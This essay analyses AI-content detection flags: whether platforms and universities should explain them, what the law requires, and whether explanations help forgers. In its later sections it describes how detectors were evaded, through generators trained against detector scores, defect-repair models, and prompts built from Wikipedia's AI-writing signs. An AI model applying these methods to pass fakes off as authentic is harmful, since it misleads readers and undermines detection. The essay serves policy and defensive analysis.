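| Nonsense text | 0.22 |
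| Unnatural background | 0.18 |

The heatmaps matched nonsense text poorly, even though it is among the easiest reasons for a reader to check. When a picture contained a person, people concentrated on the face and hands, and the machine heatmaps matched the human ones best in pictures without people. Poletti and colleagues conclude that detectors combine many low-level features instead of isolating a single meaningful defect. The method may explain part of the low similarity, because each reason covers only some of the clicks, leaving a smaller target to match. When the researchers pooled all the reasons about visual quality, the best similarity rose to 0.47.

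The study ranks methods by how well they match human expectations, which measures plausibility. Poletti and colleagues assume that the papers introducing these methods already showed them to be faithful. The results from Biswas count against that assumption, since the same method was faithful on some generators and useless on others. Choosing the heatmap that best matches human expectations could also hide a detector's reliance on something people would never notice. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue for similar reasons.

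Language models trained on human writing have the opposite problem, because they readily give reasons that sound human. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 3,738 reasons from 19 models that judged 198 portraits. The best model classified 92.8 percent correctly, compared with 88.5 percent for people in their twenties. "Over-smooth" was the most common complaint. When models cited it, they were right 24.4 percentage points more often than usual on AI-generated portraits, but 77.6 points less often on real photographs.

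Models mostly described portraits as over-smooth when they also called them AI-generated, whether or not that verdict was right. The description is therefore weak evidence once a reader knows the verdict. Among portraits that models called AI-generated, those described as over-smooth were only 12.2 percentage points more likely to actually be AI-generated than the others. Smoothness may still be the models' real reason, since a model that flags faces because they look too smooth would produce the same pattern.

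None of the reasons expressed uncertainty, although 49.1 percent of people in an earlier study said they relied partly on feeling or intuition. Some models also use stock phrases. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 96 percent of the reasons GPT-5.1 gave for calling an image real were phrases such as "textures look natural", compared with 14 percent of people's reasons.

### Whether an unfaithful reason is worse than none

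Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" when its faithfulness has legal consequences. People given a bare verdict at least know that they don't know why the system reached it, but a convincing false explanation hides this from them and can also hide a fault in the detector. The detectors that responded to Nano-Banana's trace could often identify a picture even after the edit had been undone. If a language model explained such a flag by pointing to an odd shadow, the operator would have no reason to suspect a problem, and a photographer who disproved the claim about the shadow would not have addressed the real cause of the flag.

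A stated reason can be useful even if it isn't the detector's real reason, because most readers want to know about the picture, not the detector. If a hand really has six fingers, that is worth knowing even if the detector never detected it. It may even be more useful than the detector's real reason, which often repeats evidence already included in the score.

This reply works only if the observation is true, rare in authentic pictures and independent of the verdict, which is unlikely when a language model has to justify the word "fake". A better procedure would give the picture to a second model without the verdict and let it report that it found nothing. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar safeguard in preparing their training data. One model proposed evidence with the original photograph available, and another, which received only the edited picture, had to confirm each claim. Human reviewers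 still rated 17.8 percent of the surviving explanations unacceptable and only 19.3 percent fully acceptable. Most errors were overly specific claims about texture, lighting, perspective or boundaries.

The reply is stronger than the objection for someone deciding whether to believe a post, provided the flag doesn't present the observation as the detector's reason. For example, a flag could read, "Our detector flagged this picture. A separate check found six fingers on the left hand." This is accurate even if the detector responded to something else. A reader who counts five fingers can see that the separate check was wrong, but the wording doesn't imply that the detector's evidence was wrong too.

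That wording isn't enough for an operator who needs to repair the detector, or for someone who wants to know why it flagged their work. They need the detector's real reason, even though it may also help forgers. Sometimes that reason will be that the detector responded to a pattern across the whole image that people cannot see. Few readers could check this, but it would stop the photographer from arguing about a shadow.

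## What is owed to people whose work is flagged

The argument from contestability concerns the person whose work is flagged rather than the reader. A flag can damage someone's reputation, reduce their reach or lose them a degree, and automated flags are sometimes wrong. People can contest a wrong flag only if they know what it is based on. A photographer who appeals by explaining an odd shadow, when the detector responded to something else, will probably lose. Whoever applies the flag therefore owes them its grounds, even if the same explanation would not improve readers' judgement.

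If people whose work is flagged are owed reasons, they are owed them even if experiments find that the reasons don't help readers. People accused of an offence are entitled to hear the charge whether or not this makes the jury more accurate. But it isn't obvious that a flag harms the person whose work is flagged, or that they need to know the reasons for it to contest it.

### Whether a label is a penalty

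Platforms present labels as neutral information. Instagram states that it "does not penalize content on the basis of an AI label", according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*. Labels also began as a milder alternative to removal. The Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy* recounts how the board urged Meta to label, rather than remove, manipulated media that broke no other rule.

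A label can still do harm without being a penalty. When it is applied to authentic work, it falsely presents something a person made as machine-made. In the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues, people who believed that a picture was AI-generated rated the outlet lower, even when the photograph was real. News photographers are paid for having been at the scene, so a wrong label harms them more like a false statement in a newspaper than like a fine. Someone who posts a holiday snapshot loses almost nothing. The experiments on belief found small average effects, so a wrong label by itself is serious mainly for people whose livelihood depends on authenticity.

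Loss of reach is easier to establish, and it became a bigger risk for photographers in December 2026. Meta previously required labels only on realistic video and audio, but the policy it announced on 2 December also covers photorealistic images. Unlabelled ones disappear from Explore, suggested Reels and feed recommendations, although existing followers can still see them. An account that repeatedly posts unlabelled AI content can lose its eligibility for recommendations altogether.

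Officially, Meta penalises people for failing to label AI content, not for using AI. But when a creator says there was nothing to label, the outcome depends on whether Meta trusts its detection system or the creator. Hutchinson expects the expanded enforcement to produce more false positives.

The remedies also give people who did not use AI a reason to say they did. According to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta will not recommend a restricted post again until its creator declares AI use or wins a review. Suppose an authentic photograph would get 10,000 views from recommendations, 80 percent of them in the first three days. If a review takes three days and succeeds, the photographer gets only about 2,000 of those views. Falsely declaring AI use on the first day would preserve nearly all 10,000, because labelled posts keep their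 reach. Instagram says it handles most reviews quickly, which would reduce the loss, but even a one-day delay matters for a news picture.

A false declaration would mislabel the photograph with the photographer's apparent consent. If Meta then counted the declaration as confirmation that its system was right, the system would look more accurate than it is.

### How ordinary photographs came to carry the label

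The scale of labelling makes some errors inevitable. Meta reported that Facebook users saw "AI info" labels on more than 360 million pieces of content in 29 days of October 2024. An error rate of one in a thousand would have meant more than 360,000 wrongly labelled pieces. The true rate is unknown, and some labels came from creators' own declarations.

Most of the errors that photographers complained about in 2024 were not failures to recognise a real photograph. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) describes a picture of the Galata Tower in Istanbul that got the label because someone had removed a speck of dust in Photoshop. As a workaround, PetaPixel pasted a picture edited with Generative Fill, Photoshop's tool for adding generated content, into a new document and saved it again. Instagram did not flag the copy, though it looked the same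 as the original, so the label evidently depended on data attached to the original file.

Photographers had to find out by trial and error what triggered Instagram's "Made with AI" label. Meta had said only that it relied on "industry-shared signals" and on people's own declarations. A month later, PetaPixel's *Meta is 'Evaluating' After Backlash Against Instagram's 'Made With AI' Tags* (2024) reported that the trigger was still unclear. Small adjustments with Generative Fill seemed to set off the label, but some users reported that they didn't. According to the article, one reason the label upset photographers is that they associate generative AI with companies that trained it on their work without permission.

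In the Galata Tower case, the signal may have been accurate, since software had changed a few pixels, but the phrase "Made with AI" misdescribed the photograph. Meta addressed that complaint in July 2024 by changing the label to "AI info", which makes a weaker claim. The change reduced the harm to photographers but gave no more information about what had triggered the label.

In early September 2026, The Verge reported that Instagram users were again finding an "AI Content" label on images they had neither made nor edited with generative tools, while real AI images went unlabelled. AInauten's *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* repeats these complaints. A longer summary, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), adds that the background remover in Canva, a design program, was one of the triggers. It suggests that Meta may be reading data in the file instead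 of recognising generated imagery, but says an overly broad detector could also be the cause.

Removing a background adds no invented content to a picture, although programs often use AI to find the subject's outline. Whether the picture deserves an AI label therefore depends on which uses of AI should count. A creator who knew that background removal had triggered the label could argue the point from Meta's own policy, which, according to KBY Technologies, exempts minor edits such as background blur. A creator who sees only "AI Content" can't make this argument, and may not even connect the label with Canva.

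These reports show that wrong or misleading labels occur, but not how often, because users who complain are not a random sample. There are better measurements of missed fakes. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. In a later audit with more than 200 images and videos, Indicator again found the labelling inconsistent. Indicator did not upload authentic photographs in either audit to see how many would be labelled, which is the test a photographer would want.

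### What a person needs to contest a flag

People can sometimes contest a flag without knowing its grounds. A photographer can submit the original camera file and the frames taken before and after, and a student can submit drafts. A fair reviewer might accept either.

But people who don't know why their work was flagged may offer proof that doesn't address the reason. A camera file shows that the photographer took the picture, but it doesn't rebut a record that Photoshop later filled part of it with generated pixels. A photographer who knows about the record can reply that the fill covered a speck of dust, while one who assumes a pixel detector was responsible will send raw files and lose the appeal.

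Giving a reason for a flag also constrains the reviewer. If a platform handles a complaint by running the same detector on the same picture, it will get the same score and uphold the flag. But when the platform has given a reason, the person complaining can show that it is false or doesn't justify the label. This works only if the stated reason is the system's actual one.

However, the real reason for a flag is sometimes almost impossible to contest. If a picture was flagged only because the detector gave it a score of 0.83, the photographer can't refute that, because it is true. It would be more useful to give the photographer the detector's false-positive rate on similar photographs, or a reviewer willing to set the score aside. When a system can't give grounds that anyone could examine, it is fairer to attach lighter consequences to its verdict. A platform might reasonably put a tentative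 label on a post because of an unexplained score, but that score alone is a poor basis for cutting someone's income.

People don't always need the reasons for a flag to appeal it, and reasons alone are never enough, but they make an appeal much easier to bring and harder to dismiss.

In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, a wrong verdict lowered belief in true headlines further when it came with an explanation. This supports leaving explanations off public flags, but not withholding them from the person flagged, who needs to know the grounds. A photographer whose work is wrongly flagged could reasonably prefer to receive the reason privately and have the public see only the verdict, since a mistaken reason can still be persuasive.

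Instagram has begun to do something like this. When it detects signs of AI in a picture, it shows the creator a notice before they post. KBY Technologies reports that tapping the notice reveals the signals and, where available, the tool that added them. A photographer who sees the name of an editing program can check what it did and export the picture again. The notice takes Meta little extra work, because the system already has the information. It will help less if a signal doesn't include the tool's name or if Meta detects the supposed AI use only after the picture is posted.

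### Students and detector scores

A student has more at stake than most photographers, and usually less information with which to contest a flag. Text detectors typically give a teacher a percentage and highlight the suspicious sentences. In Turnitin's detector, one of the most widely used, the percentage is the share of the text that the software classifies as AI-written, but a teacher could easily misread it as the probability that the student cheated. The highlighting shows which sentences the software flagged but not why, so the student has no factual claim to dispute.

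Turnitin has put its AI detector's false-positive rate for whole documents below 1 percent, and it advises teachers not to rely on the score alone. When Vanderbilt University switched off the detector in August 2023, it said it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before. Even at a 1 percent rate, about 750 of them could have been wrongly flagged.

Errors accumulate for each student as well. Someone who writes 40 essays during a degree, each with a 1 percent chance of a wrong flag, has this chance of receiving at least one:

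1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33

That calculation assumes that errors are random. In practice they may depend on a student's writing style, so a few students would be wrongly flagged repeatedly and most would not be. A disciplinary panel could then treat a second flag as confirmation of the first, even though the same writing habit caused both.

There is good evidence that writing style affected early detectors' verdicts. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors called 61 percent of the essays AI-generated, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. They made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The likely cause is that detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with smaller vocabularies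 write more predictably. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to about 12 percent. Detectors have changed since then, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones, but a student accused today still needs to know how the tool performs on writers like them.

A student, Orion Newby, sued Adelphi University in New York state court after it found him responsible for using AI on an essay that Turnitin's detector had flagged. The judge held that the finding had no valid basis and ordered the university to clear his record.

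The ruling gives students only limited help. In cases like this, New York courts review whether the university followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision, rather than deciding for themselves who wrote the essay. A student can therefore win because the evidence was too weak without gaining any general right to learn how a detector works. Few students can afford to sue, either. A university could do more for them by treating a score as a reason to investigate, then looking at drafts and version histories and talking to the student about the essay. The university should bear the burden of proof, since a student who typed an essay in one sitting has no drafts to produce.

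### What the law requires

European and Californian laws address several parts of this problem, but most of the rules concern the makers of AI content rather than people whose work is wrongly flagged.

| Rule | Verdict it requires | Evidence it requires | Appeal against a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | What restriction the platform imposed | Facts relied on, rule broken, any use of automation | Yes, through Articles 20 and 21 |
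| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure of deepfakes and some AI-written text | Machine-readable marks in generated content | No |
| EU Code of Practice, Measures 2.1 to 2.4 | Whether a provider's marks are present | Type of technique behind the result, and details in the mark | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | Whether a provider's system made or altered the content | Provenance data found in the file | No |

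Article 17 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to the argument from contestability. When a platform restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, it must send the person who posted it a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automated means, which rule the post broke and why, and how to seek redress. It must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and detailed enough to reasonably allow the person to seek redress effectively.

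It is less clear whether Article 17 covers labels, but on its wording it probably doesn't cover an ordinary AI label. It lists restrictions on a post's visibility, such as removal or demotion, and restrictions on payments, service and accounts. A label that doesn't change a post's ranking isn't obviously any of these. The restriction also has to be a response to illegal content or a breach of terms, whereas platforms put "AI info" on posts that break no rule. The European Commission's public database of statements of reasons does list "labelled content" among the visibility restrictions that platforms can report, but a database category doesn't settle what the law means.

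Meta's December rule, by contrast, removes posts from recommendations because their creators broke a labelling requirement. Since this restricts the posts' visibility for a breach of terms, in the EU Meta owes those creators a statement of reasons. Telling them only that it detected undisclosed AI content would arguably fall short, because a photographer couldn't tell whether to dispute a record in the file or a detector's score.

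Under Article 20, the creator can then complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. That safeguard matters at Meta. Harrison Dupré reports that staff told The Guardian in November that the push towards automated moderation had been a "mess", which the company disputes. Article 21 adds independent dispute-settlement bodies, but their decisions don't bind the platform.

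Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and requires those who use the systems to disclose deepfakes and certain published texts on matters of public interest. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reported. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. These duties do not require a platform or a school that flags someone's work to say why. They could help indirectly, because as more generated content carries a reliable mark, platforms and schools would have less excuse for relying on guesswork.

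The Commission published a voluntary code on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply with the Act. The code, written by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, covers evidence in more detail than the Act does. Under Measure 2.1, providers that sign the code will offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their own system. Users can download a signed, time-stamped result with a hash that ties it to the file. Someone accused of using a particular generator could attach a negative result to an appeal. But the result would show only that the tool found none of that provider's marks, and the accuser could still name another generator or suggest that the marks had been removed.

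Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation in unmarked content, is optional under Measure 2.2. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that such methods "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's quality requirements. Signatories may also restrict the results to verified experts. This judgement concerns what the Act requires of providers and doesn't forbid others to use forensic detectors, but it is a problem for a school that punishes students based on a detector's result.

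Measure 2.3 requires results that ordinary people can understand. As far as is technically feasible, results must indicate whether the finding comes from metadata, a watermark, forensic detection or something else. Photographers on Instagram lacked this information in 2024. If a mark contains further information, the result must include it. Providers may also show how much of the content their system changed and where. The code encourages them to offer detailed results in tiers to avoid confusing the public. Measure 2.4, also optional, encourages guidance on how to interpret results.

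The code lets providers restrict the tools that detect watermarks in plain text to verified experts with a legitimate need, because these watermarks are less reliable than those in pictures. Its examples of such experts include educational organisations but not the people they accuse. A university could therefore obtain a result that an accused student cannot reproduce. Unless the university shares the full result and lets someone independent repeat the test, the student would still be exposed to the kind of misleading result that the restriction is supposed to protect the public from.

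California's AI Transparency Act also requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool. The tool must let people check whether the company's system created or altered an image, video or audio clip. It must also show any provenance data it finds about the system, but no personal data. A 2025 amendment delayed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to let users inspect the provenance data in posts. A photographer could then see the record behind a label like the one on the Galata Tower picture, even if the platform gave no reason.

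The Californian tools don't have to cover text, so the university's own rules still matter most for a student accused of using AI on an essay.

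## Whether explanations help forgers evade detection

A photographer who wants to contest a flag needs to know its real grounds, but a forger could use the same information to get the next fake past the detector. Platforms can't easily tell the two apart, because both are people whose uploads they have flagged. The argument for keeping reasons secret has four premises:

1. A faithful explanation, one that reports what actually drove the decision, tells forgers which features raised the detector's score.
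2. Forgers can change those features cheaply.
3. They could not learn as much from verdicts alone.
4. The loss of detection does more harm than the explanations do good.

If all four are true, platforms should show the verdict and withhold the reasons.

In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) describe a broader version of the problem, in which detectors become easier to evade as they become more accessible. The paper draws on consultations with ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human rights work, so it offers informed judgement rather than experimental results. Providing explanations that non-technical users can follow can also conflict with adopting disclosure practices that deter adversaries. Recommendations from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge had asked for both a year earlier, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report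 (June 2020)*.

### When altering a fake is worth the cost

Computer scientists study this kind of problem as "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can spend money or effort to change whatever it measures. Contestant does this when acceptance is worth more than the least it would have to spend to be accepted.

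Their example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, which correlates with success at school. Parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, a book costs $5 and parents value a place at $200. Parents will buy up to 39 books, so any family that already owns at least 61 can get in. If the school foresees this and announces a threshold of 139, only families that already own at least 100 will find it worthwhile to meet it.

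The school gets the pupils it wanted without keeping its rule secret, but families with between 100 and 138 books have to buy more needlessly. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this "social burden". A platform that expects forgers to clean up their fakes could similarly flag pictures at a lower score, but more photographers would have to contest wrong flags. People other than forgers also try to get round automated systems. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives the example of activists who spend time altering their posts to avoid moderation tools.

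Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A classifier designed to account for gaming was more accurate than a standard one, even when there was little gaming. But they accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well.

For a forger, the decision comes down to whether

value of avoiding the flag > cost of finding its cause + cost of changing it

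An explanation lowers the cost of finding what caused a flag, but not the cost of changing it. Suppose avoiding a flag is worth $100 to a forger, finding the cause unaided costs $150, and changing it costs $20. The forger won't bother without an explanation but will with one. If the change cost $500, the explanation would make no difference. It would also make little difference if the forger could see the cause by looking at the picture.

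### Explanations as a guide to repair

There is good evidence that explanations can help people remove defects from generated images. Kang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *LEGION*, built a model that detects generated images, outlines their defects and describes them in words. They also used the model to help generators produce more realistic pictures.

In that second role, its explanations guided the repair of 200 generated images. An automated score that predicts which pictures people will prefer rose from 31.24 to 33.36 out of 100 when a generator redrew the whole image, and from 29.57 to 30.20 when it redrew only the defective regions. These gains are small and may come partly from the extra attempts, since there was no comparison group repaired without explanations. Kang and colleagues also did not test whether detectors still caught the repaired images.

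*GenShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined detection and correction in one model. Twenty volunteers checked 50 corrected pictures for three broad kinds of defect. On average, they still found a given kind in 16 percent of GenShield's pictures, compared with 37 percent of LEGION's and 21 percent of the best general-purpose image editor's.

Learning to correct images also made GenShield a better detector. Its accuracy rose from 96.4 percent with training in detection alone to 98.8 percent with training in both tasks, so its errors fell by two thirds. Research on removing defects can therefore help defenders as well as forgers. But Xu and colleagues did not test whether other detectors could recognise the corrected images. They write that the work's implications for society "do not warrant separate discussion here", which is hard to accept for a system that makes generated images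 look more like photographs.

These systems are stronger evidence that defects are easy to repair than that faithful reasons reveal how a detector works. LEGION's verdict comes from a separately trained component, so its descriptions of defects don't show what led to the verdict. The descriptions still helped with repairs, because that only requires identifying a real defect.

Getting past a detector is harder if it responds to something other than what its explanation cites. The detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested, for example, responded mainly to a trace across the whole image, so a forger who repaired only the region a flag cited would often fail to fool them. Faithful descriptions of hidden traces would help forgers most, and most readers can't use those descriptions anyway.

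People have already used public reasons in this way with text. Wikipedia's volunteers maintain a guide to the signs of AI writing. In January 2026, a technology entrepreneur turned 24 of the listed patterns into instructions for a chatbot to avoid them and published the instructions for anyone to use, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted in beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes this as one of several attempts to make AI writing sound less like AI.

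Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* asks editors not to treat the signs as the problems to fix, because this "could just make detection harder". The signs matter to Wikipedia mainly because they point to more serious problems that are harder to see. Even if a forger removes every sign of AI from a false story, evidence that the story is false remains useful.

### What scores and verdicts teach

The case for secrecy also depends on forgers learning much less from bare verdicts than from explanations. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *RealGen* that an image generator can improve a great deal without written reasons. They had two detectors score its pictures for realism and trained it to score higher, while a third measure kept the pictures faithful to the user's request. One of the detectors was designed to explain its verdicts, but the training used only its estimate of how likely each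 picture was to be real.

The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 100. In the last column, a language model also expanded the user's request before the generator drew the picture. For the bottom row, GPT-5 chose the more realistic of two pictures, one generated and one real.

| Measure | Before training | After training | With expanded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Real" score from detector A, used in training | 40.9 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
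| "Real" score from detector B, used in training | 21.3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| "Real" score from a detector not used in training | 14.9 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| Comparisons won against real photographs | 12.6% | 43.4% | 50.2% |

The third row matters most for secrecy because the generator never received feedback from that detector. The detector's average "real" score for the generator's pictures still more than doubled, so training against some detectors also helped against another. Forgers who train against public detectors can therefore get better at evading one that a platform keeps secret. But an average score of 38 still leans towards "fake", and averages don't show how many pictures would have escaped a flag.

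Ye and colleagues trained RealGen using detector scores, which contain more information than verdicts. A forger who sees a score rise from 20 to 30 learns that a change helped, but one who sees only that both pictures were flagged does not. The researchers could also run the detectors as often as they liked, whereas platforms can limit uploads and watch for people who test many versions of the same picture.

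Even so, someone who can keep trying doesn't need to know why an attempt failed. If each new version of a fake has the same independent chance of escaping, the average number of attempts needed is

1 / (1 − detection rate)

Leibowicz and colleagues estimate that a detector that is 99.9 percent accurate would fail after about 1,000 variations. The same calculation gives an average of five attempts at 80 percent detection, and 1.5 at the 33 percent labelling rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on four platforms. At that rate, most forgers would succeed on the first attempt and have no flag to learn from. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a detector that catches one version will probably catch a similar one, so the true numbers could be much higher.

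Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions and details may leak. Leibowicz and colleagues are more sympathetic to secrecy. They point out that fraud prevention often relies on a period of obscurity, though many computer security researchers object to depending on it.

Explanations help unskilled forgers most, at least until somebody builds what they teach into an app. A state agency with its own researchers can train against a detector's scores on a large scale, so it gains little from a sentence on why one picture was flagged. A teenager making fakes of classmates with a phone app can't do that, but can follow a plainly worded reason.

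Withholding reasons also can't make a weak detector accurate. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the model that ranked first on Facebook's specially made videos was about 83 percent accurate on them but only about 57 percent accurate on videos from real users, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. Nobody had made the users' videos to defeat the competitors' detectors. Those figures are from 2020, but a platform with a detector that poor would lose little by giving reasons.

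### Expert readers whose cues became known

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tested what happens when a writer knows which clues readers use. After five expert readers had judged four sets of articles, the researchers paid each to list the clues they relied on. They combined the lists into a guide, then asked a language model to write 30 articles that would evade a detector that used the guide. The experts judged these articles mixed with 30 by human journalists.

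The experts' majority vote was right about all 60 articles. Four of the five experts each caught between 87 and 100 percent of the disguised articles. The fifth caught none, but had caught only 17 percent of the same model's undisguised articles, so the disguise explains little of that failure. The experts were less confident, and gave the lowest possible confidence rating in 15 percent of their judgements. One expert wrongly flagged 23 percent of the human articles, up from 7 percent in the previous set, which suggests that harder fakes can lead to more false accusations.

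Most automatic detectors did much worse, but Pangram, a commercial detector, still caught 90 percent of the disguised articles. The last column of the table shows the share of disguised articles caught divided by the share of undisguised ones caught.

| Reader or detector | Undisguised articles caught | Disguised articles caught | Detection kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 96.7% | 100% | 103% |
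| Pangram | 100% | 90.0% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 76.7% | 46.7% | 61% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 86.7% | 23.3% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, using the experts' guide | 80.0% | 3.3% | 4% |

The last row shows the danger of relying on a published checklist. GPT-4o looked for the clues in the guide, but the articles avoided them, and it missed nearly all of the articles. It caught only 6.7 percent without the guide, so its reliance on the guide was not the only problem. The experts could still recognise the articles because the disguise was incomplete and each expert noticed different things, so an article that fooled one of them usually didn't fool the majority.

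This is encouraging evidence that detection can still work after disclosure, but it comes from five people reading American non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. The model also had no chance to learn from failed attempts, and models have improved a lot since the experiment. The method would also be too expensive for a platform to use on ordinary posts. The experts earned $2 per article, so having five people read a million posts would cost $10 million.

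### How much detection a platform could afford to lose

Explaining flags can be worthwhile even if it makes some fakes harder to catch, because each remaining flag may persuade more readers. The effect on belief depends on both:

share of belief prevented = detection rate × share of readers whom a flag stops

Suppose, hypothetically, that a detector catches 80 percent of fakes and a bare flag stops 30 percent of the readers who would otherwise have believed them. Bare flags then prevent 24 percent of the belief in fakes (0.80 × 0.30). If an explained flag stops 40 percent of those readers, the platform prevents the same amount of belief when it catches only 60 percent of fakes (0.60 × 0.40). In this example, explaining flags does net harm only if detection falls below 60 percent.

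In general, the lowest acceptable detection rate is

current rate × (share stopped by a bare flag / share stopped by an explained flag)

In this example, giving reasons is worthwhile as long as the detector keeps at least 75 percent of its detection rate. Pangram kept more than that in the experiment by Russell and colleagues, while GPTZero, Fast-DetectGPT and GPT-4o kept less. But those figures apply only if everyone who generates text uses the disguise. If only a quarter did, GPTZero's overall detection rate would fall from 77 percent to 69 percent, which is 90 percent of its original rate.

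A platform could tolerate some forgers escaping completely. If a quarter of fakes came from forgers who learned from the explanations to avoid every flag, and the detector still caught 80 percent of the rest, it would catch 60 percent of all fakes. But a platform should weight each fake by its audience rather than count them all equally, because the forgers who take the most trouble may also reach the most people.

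The result depends heavily on how much explanations help readers. Drolsbach and colleagues estimate that a flag improves discernment by 5.5 points and an explanation adds another 2.5. If those estimates applied to AI flags, detection could fall from 80 to 55 percent before the loss outweighed the benefit of explanations. But if only one reader in ten read the explanation, that break-even rate would rise to about 77 percent. In a feed where hardly anyone reads explanations, even a small loss of detection could outweigh their benefit.

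Two other complications matter less. Missed fakes may gain some credibility because other posts carry labels. If this led another 3 percent of readers to believe each missed fake, the break-even rate in the original example would rise only from 60 to 61 percent. The detection rate would also fall gradually, and platforms can update their detectors. If the rate fell steadily from 80 to 50 percent between updates, it would average 65 percent, still above the break-even rate.

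The calculation also omits people whose authentic work gets flagged, so a small net loss among readers would not justify denying those people reasons.

### Which reasons survive disclosure

Some evidence works almost as well after forgers learn that a flag relied on it, so the argument for secrecy doesn't apply equally to all reasons. Digital signatures are the clearest case, because the method is already public and its security depends on a private key that the explanation doesn't reveal. Forgers can remove a signed record, as platforms often do by accident, but knowing that a flag relied on one doesn't help them forge another.

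Showing the original photograph is also fairly safe. A forger can't withdraw a picture that a newspaper has published, and the comparison exposes every later copy of the fake. The forger could start from an unpublished picture next time, or generate a whole scene, but anyone who alters a famous photograph already knows that the original exists. Other footage of an event is similarly hard to defeat, because the forger would have to alter other people's recordings.

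A platform can disclose that it found a watermark without revealing the secret key, but the disclosure may encourage a forger to remove the watermark or use a generator that doesn't add one.

Fragile artifacts have the least protection. A detector has no equivalent of a private key that the operator can replace while keeping the same method. If the detector depends on one faint pattern, that pattern is the secret, and the operator may have to retrain the detector once forgers learn to avoid it. Obvious defects are a partial exception. Forgers can see a sixth finger as easily as readers can, so pointing it out reveals little, though it could still help someone who produces thousands of fakes and has no time to inspect them.

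The reasons that still work after forgers learn them are also the easiest for readers to check, so platforms rarely have to choose between helping readers and withholding information from forgers. The choice is hardest when a picture has no known original, signed record or watermark, and the detector's score may be the only evidence.

### Partial disclosure, delay and access by role

For those pictures, a platform could disclose the type of evidence but not the details. A photographer who reads "Our detector flagged this picture, and we found no provenance record" knows to send the camera file instead of disputing a record from an editing program, while a forger learns very little. The photographer still can't check whether the detector made a mistake, so this approach works only if a human reviewer considers the camera file and is willing to overrule the score.

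A platform that uses several independent signals could also disclose only one of them. Suppose it has five and each catches half of all fakes. Together they catch 97 percent, and if forgers learn to defeat one, the other four still catch 94 percent. But if different flags disclose different signals, forgers can collect the reasons and learn to defeat more of them. With three signals defeated, the platform catches 75 percent, and with four it catches only 50. Real signals overlap, so five of them would catch less than 97 percent even before forgers defeated any.

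Platforms could also make their decisions less predictable. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) considers randomised classifiers, which can give different answers for the same input. A forger who passed one test could fail the next. But photographers would face the same uncertainty, and a flag that depends partly on chance is hard to defend.

Delaying the response to a fake makes it harder for forgers to learn by trial and error. Leibowicz and colleagues rank responses by how much they reveal to forgers. Immediately labelling or removing a specific item gives the strongest signal, while a delayed response to an account that doesn't identify the item gives a weak one. Publishing only overall statistics gives none. But the responses that reveal least to forgers also help readers least. If a fake gets most of its views on the first day, a label added on the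 second day comes too late for most viewers.

The platform would do better to delay only the details. It could immediately show the verdict and any evidence that is safe to disclose, then publish a fuller technical explanation after updating the detector. Researchers could then check old decisions without helping forgers defeat the current system. A photographer with a news picture can't wait that long, so appeals would need a faster route.

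Leibowicz and colleagues propose sharing the strongest detectors with a small group of trusted organisations and giving vetted journalists and civil society groups limited, monitored access to weaker ones. More serious cases would be passed to the better detectors. A platform could likewise let fact-checkers and independent reviewers see all the reasons for a flag, while showing the public only the evidence less likely to help forgers.

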